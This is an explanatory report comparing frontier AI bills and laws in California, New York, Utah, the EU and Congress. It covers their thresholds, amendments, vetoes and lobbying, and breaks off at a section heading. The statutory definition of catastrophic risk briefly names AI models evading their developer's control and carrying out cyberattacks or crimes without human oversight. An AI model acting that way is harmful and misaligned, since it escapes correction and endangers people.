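# Which design features of frontier AI bills drew effective opposition, and which became law

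## The bills, the laws and the vocabulary

A frontier AI bill would regulate the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because those models might cause severe harm. Since 2023, legislators in California, New York and other American states, in Congress and in the European Union have tried to regulate these companies, and several of their proposals are now law. The state laws are mostly transparency laws, which require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but do not set the safety standard. Earlier, more demanding versions lost provisions, sometimes because opponents objected and sometimes for other reasons. Telling those cases apart requires some technical vocabulary, a list of the texts, and some idea of how late in the legislative process a bill can still change.

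### Models, compute and weights

An AI model like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the model outputs for a given input. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly run the model on a vast body of text and other data, measure how far off its predictions are, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), a news report on the New York law, describes weights as the files that contain what the AI has learned. Anyone with a copy of those files can run and alter the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. Models whose developers release these files on purpose are called open-weight models.

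Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process uses, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). For language models that use every weight at every step, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. A model with one trillion weights and about 17 trillion tokens of data needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips would need just under four months, and in practice longer, since chips rarely reach full speed in a training run.

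California wrote that figure of 10^26 into law. In everyday use, a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of California's SB 53, also refers loosely to the largest and most powerful systems. A statute needs a more precise definition. SB 53 first defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. New York now uses the same figure, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a guide to the amended New York act by the law firm DWT. The European Union's term, "general-purpose AI model", is broader and includes many models well short of the frontier.

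Compute is used here as a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure and which nobody knows for certain until training is over. Compute does not always predict capability accurately, and much of the argument about who should be covered starts from that mismatch.

Fine-tuning is further training of a completed model on new data, for example to improve its legal drafting or weaken its tendency to refuse certain requests. It usually takes a small fraction of the original compute. Both the fine-tuned model and an unmodified copy are derivatives of the original. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York's compute total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score) or material modification by the developer. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold just by dividing training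 into stages.

### Why legislators single out the developer

Much AI legislation regulates how people use a system. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) contrasts California's approach with Colorado's AI Act, which regulates the development and deployment of "high-risk" systems regardless of model size. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, similarly notes that the many bills on algorithmic discrimination place duties on any organisation that uses AI tools. Frontier AI bills mostly place no duties on these users. DWT's lawyers note that a company that only uses, hosts, licenses or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under the New York law, so a hospital that buys a chatbot subscription does not have to file anything.

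The case for regulating developers rests partly on what they know about their models. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, observes that a few private laboratories have developed these models largely out of public view, and that in some domains the systems could operate autonomously at or beyond human ability. The developer sees the model first and decides what safeguards it ships with. Regulating developers is also practical because the computing these models require is so expensive that few companies would be covered.

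SB 53 and the amended New York law both define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or extortion, if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a biased hiring tool, however many people it affects.

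Tran divides the debate into three camps, following the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. "Accelerationists" regard fast AI development as essential to economic and geopolitical leadership. "Safetyists" want caution because they fear existential harm, and "skeptics" think that talk of distant catastrophe distracts from present problems such as fraud, bias and disinformation. The labels are crude, but they explain why people who disagree about nearly everything else can oppose the same frontier AI bill.

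The distinction between a frontier developer and a large frontier developer also recurs. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or begins to train, a model above the compute threshold. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. In California and New York, the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

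### The main texts

Seven texts carry most of the story. The table gives them in rough order of date, with their position in early December 2026.

| Text | In one line | Date and outcome | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose AI models | Documentation duties for providers of general-purpose models, with risk duties for the most capable | Entry into force on 1 August 2024 | Applicable since 2 August 2025 |
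| California SB 1047 | Safeguards against catastrophic harm, under a new state board | Veto on 29 September 2024 | Dead |
| California SB 53 | Public safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | Signature on 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As amended, close to SB 53 | Signature in December 2025; amendment by S8828 in March 2026 | Effective 1 January 2027 |
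| Utah HB 286 | Transparency duties for frontier developers | Died in 2026 | Dead |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to SB 53, with independent audits | Signature in July 2026 | Effective at the start of 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | National rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Introduction on 23 July 2026 | Pending |

The two California bills are the most useful pair to compare because they share a legislature, a governor and an author, Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. The first, SB 1047, dates from 7 February 2024, according to the tracker entry in Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* presents it as a set of common-sense safeguards against attacks on critical infrastructure,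 weapons development and automated crime. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), Governor Gavin Newsom described it more drily, as a bill that would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supply the computing power to train them, to put certain safeguards and policies in place.

Newsom objected mainly to basing the framework on a model's size and cost. He then convened a group of researchers and policy experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener revised SB 53 to follow the report's recommendations more closely. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) records the governor's approval on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The Assembly committee's staff called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The two bills are not a controlled comparison,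 since the working group's report came out between the veto and the approval, and Wiener knew Newsom's objections from the veto message.

New York has enacted its law, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by the time the law takes effect. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Three states will then have frontier laws in operation, with broadly the same structure and some differences in the details.

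The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) is the least settled of the seven. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) judged it the strongest federal proposal so far but doubted that it would entirely please either safety advocates or the large technology companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the bill to June, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which reproduces the legislative record, gives 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan released a much longer discussion draft on 4 June, which probably explains the discrepancy.

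In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. A bill that has not passed by the end of a Congress lapses, and this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so any later version will have to be reintroduced under a new number. The next House will have a Democratic majority and will include Wiener, who won a seat in November.

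### Where the wording can still change

Bills rarely become law in the words their authors first filed. In the American states three late stages matter most, and they differ in who holds the pen and in how much of a paper trail they leave. (The EU works differently: the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments must adopt the same text, and their negotiators settle it between them beforehand.)

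Committee amendment is the most ordinary of the three. Each bill goes to one or more committees responsible for its subject, and the members can require changes before they approve it. If the second house of the legislature alters a bill, the first house has to vote on it again. Interest groups write to the committee, and its staff record their positions in a published analysis. A group can support a bill, oppose it, or "oppose unless amended", which means it offers to drop its opposition in exchange for specified changes.

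SB 53 shows how much a bill can change at this stage, and how late. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0, and the Assembly's privacy committee had approved it by 10 to 0. The bill was amended again on 5 September 2025, and the same committee reconsidered it on 11 September. In the committee's analysis, staff listed thirteen ways the text had been narrowed since the committee's first vote and stated explicitly that this was done to address opposition concerns. They also noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes, so a letter on file may object to an earlier version of the bill.

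A governor's veto is blunter, because California's governor can sign a policy bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature, but cannot rewrite it. The legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each house. That means 27 votes in the Senate, according to the entry for another bill Newsom vetoed in its daily file for 8 October 2024 (California State Senate (2024)). Legislators have 60 calendar days to act, excluding joint recesses, under the rule reproduced in the Assembly's file for 2 October 2024 (California State Assembly (2024)). When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's legislators had not overridden a governor in more than four decades. A veto there is therefore final in practice, and the prospect of one gives opponents leverage well before the bill reaches the governor's desk. A legislator who expects a veto may cut a provision in committee to avoid losing the whole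 bill. The governor's veto message gives stated reasons, which may not be all of them.

New York has a third route, the chapter amendment, in which the order of events seems backwards. The state constitution gives the governor 10 days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, or 30 days if it arrives while the legislature is out of session, but it sets no deadline for the legislature to deliver the bill. According to MultiState, if the Senate passed a bill first, as happened with the RAISE Act, the sponsor can ask for it to be held, and by long custom legislators wait until the governor requests it. For a controversial bill, that request can come as late as the last days of December. Legislators passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023, for instance, and the governor requested it on 22 December and vetoed it.

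During those months, the governor can negotiate changes with the legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor, then sign the original bill exactly as both houses passed it. The leaders then introduce a second bill containing the agreed changes, which the legislature also passes. The changes may be technical, or they may weaken the law considerably. No rule obliges the legislature to keep the agreement once the governor has signed, though MultiState reports that no legislature has yet broken one. Governor Kathy Hochul has used this procedure more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her.

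Both houses of the New York legislature had passed the RAISE Act by mid-June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it in December, complaining in a memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" and announcing that she and the legislature had agreed on changes. A separate bill, S8828, made those changes and brought the New York law close to SB 53. She signed it on 27 March 2026.

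The chapter amendment gives opponents a second chance to change a bill after they have lost the vote in both houses, with fewer people watching. The parties can negotiate it without a committee hearing. The record afterwards is the governor's memorandum and two texts to compare, so there is usually less evidence than in California of who asked for which change. Articles on "the RAISE Act" from the summer or autumn of 2025 can also mislead readers, because they describe the bill as the legislature passed it. Hochul signed that text unchanged in December, but the duties developers will face on 1 January 2027 are those of the March 2026 version.

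## Testing whether an objection changed a bill

When a company objects to a provision and the provision is later removed, the company may have caused the change, or someone else may have. Lobbyists and sponsors both have reason to overstate the connection, because lobbyists like to report successes to their clients and sponsors like to show that they listened. Comparing the dated versions of a bill with the letters on file provides better evidence than either side's account, though it is often still incomplete.

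### The four steps

The test is simple to state:

1. Find the provision in a dated version of the bill.
2. Find a recorded objection to that provision, also dated.
3. Compare the next version of the text.
4. Look for other explanations of whatever changed.

The date of a commentary matters because the bill may have been amended since. On 19 July 2024 the law firm Orrick (2024) summarised California's SB 1047 as requiring developers to certify their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. By the end of August the bill contained neither the office nor the perjury clause.

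An objection can be tested only if it names something an amendment could change, ideally as specifically as "Replace 72 hours with 15 days." "This bill will stifle innovation" can't be tested, because any later version of the text is consistent with it.

The comparison has four possible outcomes. A provision is deleted if nothing replaces it. It is narrowed if it survives but covers fewer developers or situations, or has weaker consequences. It is moved if another body, or another stage of the process, takes it over with its content largely intact. Otherwise it is kept. Some provisions are both moved and narrowed, and these are easy to miscount. For example, a press release about the end of an agency can be accurate even if another agency now has its powers.

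The last step, ruling out other causes, takes the most work. Other people may have asked for the same change, the sponsor may have wanted it anyway, or the governor may have privately threatened a veto. An objection counts as effective opposition only if the bill was later defeated, narrowed or stripped of a provision, and no other cause explains that outcome better. This is a judgement of probability, and it is uncertain in several of the cases below.

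### Scoring Anthropic's letter

Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 is among the best test cases in the public record. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which was about to decide on the bill. The company did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to if legislators made all the changes it proposed, and said it might if they made only some. It listed each change, often with section numbers. The committee passed the bill with amendments about three weeks later.

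Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", a requirement that the largest developers write and publish a safety plan. The state would not decide what went into the plan. Before any harm occurred, the state could punish a developer mainly for having no plan, failing to implement it or lying about it. After a catastrophe, the quality of the plan would affect the developer's liability. The company argued that AI safety was too young a field for fixed standards, and that less experienced state officials could easily require the wrong things. Its own plan had taken its leaders months to write, and the first attempt to apply it to a product had still exposed many ambiguities.

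The table compares the main requests with two later texts. The first is SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the version that both houses had passed by 29 August 2024. The second is SB 53, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it in September 2025.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
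|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Moved and narrowed: an existing agency takes its main duties, under a nine-member board | No equivalent; the Department of Technology advises the Legislature |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Narrowed: main penalties on developers require harm or an imminent risk, but injunctions remain | Penalties of up to $1 million, mainly for failing to publish, report or follow one's own plan |
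| Remove references to perjury | Deleted | Absent |
| Remove uniform pricing for computing and models | Deleted | Absent |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Kept | Absent |
| Cover a fine-tuned model only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Narrowed: a $10 million line, without the 10% alternative | No separate line |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, up from 72 hours | Kept at 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

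In August 2024, legislators deleted two of the seven provisions, narrowed three (and moved one of those) and kept two. Anthropic's assessment was similar. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, placed the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic (2024) listed the customer checks, the short reporting deadline and the breadth of the whistleblower protections among the issues that legislators had not addressed. The company now thought that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

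The numbering of the passed text still shows small traces of editing. It skips from section 22604, on cloud customers, to section 22606, on enforcement. Anthropic had asked legislators to eliminate section 22605, on uniform pricing.

The fine-tuning row shows why the whole request needs to be compared with the bill. Legislators adopted Anthropic's $10 million figure but left out the part tied to 10% of training cost, so they met the request only in part. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the two versions set the same line, because 10% of $100 million is $10 million. For a model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's rule would have set the line at $100 million, ten times higher than the one in the bill. The omission therefore matters more as training costs rise.

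Anthropic also asked for a clause making the quality of a developer's safety plan a factor in deciding, after a catastrophe, whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. The passed bill lists considerations for that decision, and the quality of the plan comes first. This is better evidence of Anthropic's influence than the removal of the uniform pricing requirement, because many people might ask for a deletion but few would suggest this clause. The evidence is still not conclusive, since "reasonable care" is a standard legal phrase and lawyers often choose the same wording independently.

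Legislators also made some changes that Anthropic had not requested. An earlier amended version, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, required independent audits from January 2028. The passed version required them from January 2026, with binding state rules for the auditors. Amodei complained in August that the auditing provisions preserved some of the pre-harm enforcement that the company had objected to.

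### Who else was asking

The table shows what changed after the letter, but not how much of that change the letter caused, because many other people were pressing legislators in the same weeks.

*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* is the best public account of the drafting. Nathan Calvin, a supporter of the bill, wrote it on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. He attributed the end of uniform pricing to feedback from "startups and larger companies", and the removal of the Frontier Model Division to people who worried about institutional overhead. He presented the $10 million threshold as protection for open-source developers. He did not name Anthropic. Calvin had a reason to describe the amendments this way, since he wanted the bill to look like the product of broad consultation, but his account fits the evidence that several groups wanted the same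 changes.

SB 1047's perjury clause was removed for several possible reasons, and the evidence does not show which was decisive. Anthropic wanted theclause removed, and louder opponents had made an issue of it. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, opponents including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the trade group Chamber of Progress claimed that developers could go to jail if other people misused their products. Transformer calls that claim misleading. The bill's supporters also had a tactical reason to drop the clause, since doing so weakened the opponents' argument. The sponsors gave up little, because, as Calvin noted, the existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still apply.

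The governor was another source of pressure, and probably the most important. The Senate had already passed the bill 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). Senator Wiener had little need to trade provisions for votes there, but he did need Governor Newsom's signature. Private conversations with the governor's staff could explain some of the August amendments, and these wouldn't appear in the letters on file.

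Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, sent Wiener her objections on 7 August 2024. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats in the House, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, wrote to Newsom and urged him to veto the bill if it reached him. They argued that methods for testing AI systems were still immature and that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers at the expense of demonstrated ones. The joint letter has the same date as the state committee's amendments, so it can hardly have caused them, though Lofgren's earlier letter might have contributed. The joint letter could easily have affected the veto six weeks later.

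It is fairly safe to say that opposition changed most of the seven provisions, but much less safe to say whose. Anthropic's influence is easier to establish for details that appeared only in its letter, and legislators adopted just some of those.

The SB 53 column needs even more caution. The veto and the expert report came between the two bills and could explain any difference between them, including the changes Anthropic appears to have won on customer checks and the 15-day deadline. Anthropic also did not get everything it wanted, since SB 53 has no counterpart to the reasonable-care clause, which was central to its 2024 proposal.

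Committee staff described the late changes to SB 53 as a response to opponents, which is unusually direct evidence of motive. But the opponents did not all want the same thing. One change raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups were complaining that the bill focused on large companies and missed small developers with dangerous models. Someone presumably wanted the higher threshold, but the most detailed opposition letter in the committee's analysis argues against any revenue threshold.

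### A veto message that does not fit the next law

In a veto message, a governor explains the decision in writing. That makes the message useful evidence of whether an objection mattered, but the evidence has limits, as Newsom's message on SB 1047 shows.

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and objected to the bill's coverage. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Newsom thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He added that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.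 He also accepted much of the sponsors' case, agreeing that California should not wait for a catastrophe, that safety protocols were necessary, and that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not.

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold for the heavier duties, so it focuses even more on large companies. By the four-step test, the feature he had criticised in writing was kept. SB 53 dropped the release ban, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the oversight board, none of which he had criticised by name.

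Many supporters of SB 1047 concluded that Newsom had not given his real reasons for vetoing it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that covered more models. He suggested that concern about the effect on industry, successful lobbying, and Newsom's presidential ambitions were likelier motives. He also pointed out that Newsom had warned about a chilling effect on small companies only weeks before he faulted the bill for exempting them. This is a strong argument that the stated reason was incomplete, but weaker evidence for any particular hidden reason, since Mowshowitz was inferring motives from the outside and was plainly angry about the result.

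On a more charitable reading of both decisions, Newsom may have objected to demanding duties triggered by size alone but been willing to accept the same trigger for lighter duties, such as publishing a plan. This fits his complaint that SB 1047 applied "stringent standards" to the most basic functions of a large system, and it is consistent with the text of SB 53.

The expert group Newsom convened after the veto is another possible explanation, because it gave him the scientific backing he had asked for. But it does not explain the coverage rule very well, because the trade groups' letter on SB 53 quotes the group's warning against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, and SB 53 contains such a threshold. The politics had also changed. In 2024, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the vetoed bill, while Anthropic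 and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the remaining industry opposition was quieter.

The veto is therefore good evidence that Newsom found SB 1047 as a whole unacceptable, but weak evidence that opponents defeated the compute threshold, even though that is the feature he wrote about.

### Utah's "unfixable" bill

Utah's HB 286 presents the opposite difficulty, since its opponents named no provision. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, modelled the bill closely on California's SB 53. The substitute version, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), reuses SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds, its requirement to publish safety plans, and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Penalties could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The main addition was a child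 protection plan for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use.

HB 286 had few of the features that caused the most trouble in California. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) stressed that the bill created no new agency, did not dictate technical design and gave trial lawyers no right to sue. The bill also had no audit or shutdown requirements and did not ban the release of a dangerous model. If those features caused earlier bills to fail, HB 286 should have passed easily.

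On 27 January 2026, a committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) recommended HB 286 by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent. On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Axios obtained the letter and reported that it gave no legal argument (*Scoop*, 2026). A source told Axios that White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks, urging him to drop the bill without proposing any changes that would satisfy them. The bill did not become law.

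*Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), from the bill tracker PRIA, shows that House members "circled" the bill on 5 February, meaning they held it on the floor calendar without a vote. The letter came a week later, so it cannot have caused the original hold, but the earlier conversations could have, since they began around the start of February. The bill went back to the Rules Committee on 3 March, and the House filed it away on 6 March. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, but PRIA lists no House floor vote, and the Better Utah Institute's tracker (2026) also lists it among the House's bills that did not pass.

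White House pressure is the best available explanation for the bill's failure, although bills can die on a floor calendar for many reasons and neither tracker gives one. The committee had backed the bill unanimously, and legislators had evidently not lost interest in regulating AI, since Utah News Dispatch's *White House blocks Utah AI bill* reports that other AI bills, including one on companion chatbots, kept moving in the same session.

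The White House probably opposed having a state law on this subject, whatever its contents. President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws late in 2025, and his AI adviser David Sacks had criticised California's law for adding to a patchwork of state rules. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a hostile commentary, points out that Sacks had praised New York's governor for bringing her state's law closer to California's SB 53. He had also said that the administration would not push back on child-safety rules. Fiefia's bill followed SB 53 and added child-safety provisions, yet the White House opposed it completely. The White House may have had an unstated objection to the child protection plan, but nothing in the published parts of the letter points to one.

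HB 286 therefore counts, with some uncertainty, as a case of effective opposition to a bill. It is not evidence against any particular feature of the bill, so a drafter who removed the penalties or raised the thresholds in response would be guessing.

### Lobbying and campaign money

It is difficult to test whether lobbying money led to a provision's removal, though that is the explanation people reach for most readily. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report their total spending each quarter and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. A company that spent $500,000 in a quarter and listed twenty bills might have spent nearly all of it, or hardly any, on a given bill. The total can show that the company was active in Sacramento, but not how much it spent seeking a particular amendment.

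Timing is more informative. Transformer, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections in the year to August 2025. Two super PACs opposed to AI regulation then appeared. Meta created one for California. The other, Leading the Future, is backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, and started with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not give the money to candidates or coordinate with them.

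On 5 September 2025, within weeks of these launches, legislators narrowed SB 53 by dropping its requirement for independent audits and cutting its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Fear of hostile spending and ordinary lobbying explain this timing equally well, since trade groups had been writing to legislators about the bill since at least 12 July. Jim Steyer, the founder of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told the Sacramento Bee that Governor Newsom "needs money from the tech industry", but that is one advocate's opinion about the governor's motive.

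In November 2025 Leading the Future announced that it would spend against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, in his campaign for Congress. A month later Governor Hochul signed the bill on the condition that the legislature pass amendments that weakened it. The threat was public while she and the legislature were negotiating. Bores's primary was in June 2026, three months after Hochul signed the amendments, so its result cannot explain them.

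Election results are more useful for judging whether sponsoring a frontier AI bill ends a career. Wiener won his seat in Congress after writing both California bills. The White House helped stop Fiefia's bill in February, but on 23 June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast. Voters in both races had many other things to consider, such as Fiefia's record on social media and data rights. Still, any legislator who gave up an audit requirement in 2025 for fear of losing votes may have overestimated the risk.

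## Setting the coverage threshold

A drafter first has to decide which developers the bill will cover. Drafters usually do this with a threshold. They pick a quantity, such as training compute, and a value, and only developers above that value take on certain duties. Thresholds are common in other fields. American banks, for example, come under heavier scrutiny from the Federal Reserve once they hold $250 billion in assets. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, gives this example but concedes that thresholds are imperfect, because most risks vary continuously and a threshold sets a sharp cutoff.

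### What a drafter can measure

Training compute is the most common threshold measure, largely for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it while budgeting, before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Methods for counting operations are fairly well settled, and the company that runs the data centre may be able to check the total.

Training cost is the same computing expressed in dollars at an assumed price. A company's revenue is even simpler to measure because it is already in the company's accounts, but it gives a regulator no information about the model.

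A capability test would measure what the model can do, such as how well it finds security holes in software. This measure comes closest to what worries legislators. But a model can't be tested until it exists, and experts disagree about which tests to trust.

An early 2024 version of SB 1047 exempted developers who could give reasonable assurance, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", because a developer could not test the model without training it and could not train it without having tested it. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it. This made the bill stricter, because every developer above the threshold now had to assess its models.

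The same bill briefly contained a second capability test. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes a May 2024 version that covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained in 2024 with 10^26 operations. As training became more efficient, the test would have covered equally capable models trained with less compute. By June, the bill no longer included this test and had a $100 million cost floor.

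The remaining option is designation, in which a regulator names models individually after weighing several criteria. One criterion might be how many people or businesses use the model. A regulator can catch models that a formula misses, but developers cannot be certain in advance whether their models will be named. User numbers are also available only after release, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn them.

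Bommasani and colleagues warn against letting companies decide alone whether a law covers them, citing an earlier New York AI policy under which many organisations disclosed nothing. They advise drafters to start from the law's purpose. A drafter who wants to spare start-ups can use revenue or headcount, while one who wants to prevent a particular misuse should test for the capability that enables it. Most frontier bills have more than one purpose, which is partly why they combine tests.

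### Two models under different laws

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria it may consider: parameter count, data set size, training cost or time, energy use, benchmark results and reach in the European market. One sign of reach is having at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that fall outside the numerical criteria.

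SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million, based on the developer's reasonable assessment of average cloud prices when training began. SB 53 kept the compute threshold, dropped the cost condition and used the $500 million revenue threshold to separate developers with only the basic duties from those with the full set.

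New York's law now uses the same two figures as California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the original RAISE Act identified large developers by their computing, and the 2026 amendment substituted the revenue test. Unlike California, New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research.

The rule of thumb for compute (six times parameters times training tokens) shows what these differences amount to. Suppose that model A has 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

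6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU threshold but 36% of the American one. To reach 10^26 with the same data, the developer would need a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters.

Model B has one trillion parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its developer is a well-funded new laboratory with $40 million in yearly revenue. Money from investors is not revenue, so the laboratory counts as small however much it has raised.

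Applying SB 1047's cost test also requires a price for computing. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, both illustrative round numbers, model A costs $50 million to train and model B about $167 million.

| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| SB 1047 | Outside | Covered |
| SB 53, as proposed in July 2025 | Outside | Outside, because revenue is under $100 million |
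| SB 53 as signed, and RAISE as amended | Outside | Covered, with the lighter duties only |

The choice of test matters most for model B. Its developer would probably have been subject to the full duties under New York's original approach, which counted computing but not revenue.

### Whether size tracks danger

In his veto message, Newsom made the best-known complaint about thresholds, that smaller models might be just as dangerous, and his expert group largely agreed. Bommasani and colleagues list several reasons why compute predicts risk poorly. Models for different kinds of material, such as text or images, need very different amounts of compute. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with less. Compute also doesn't reflect how a developer distributes a model or how widely people use it.

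Training compute also depends on the model's design, because the rule of thumb counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, and some models use a small fraction of them. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is a tenth of model A's total and below even the European threshold, although the model has more than twice as many parameters as model A.

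Bommasani and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should not base thresholds on compute alone, and that compute might work best as an easy-to-apply first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. More than 60 people and organisations commented on the group's draft. All those who discussed compute thresholds acknowledged significant flaws, but some still thought the thresholds necessary, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly.

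SB 53 partly follows the advice to use compute as a filter. Developers below the 10^26 compute threshold have no duties under the law. Large developers above it must publish a safety framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Compute therefore determines who must write a framework, and the capability test is left to the framework itself. This is a fair answer to the charge that the law treats every large model as dangerous, but it does not address the other half of Newsom's complaint, that a model below the threshold could also be dangerous.

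The California Legislature acknowledged that gap in *California SB 53* (2025). It found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### Whether start-ups would be caught

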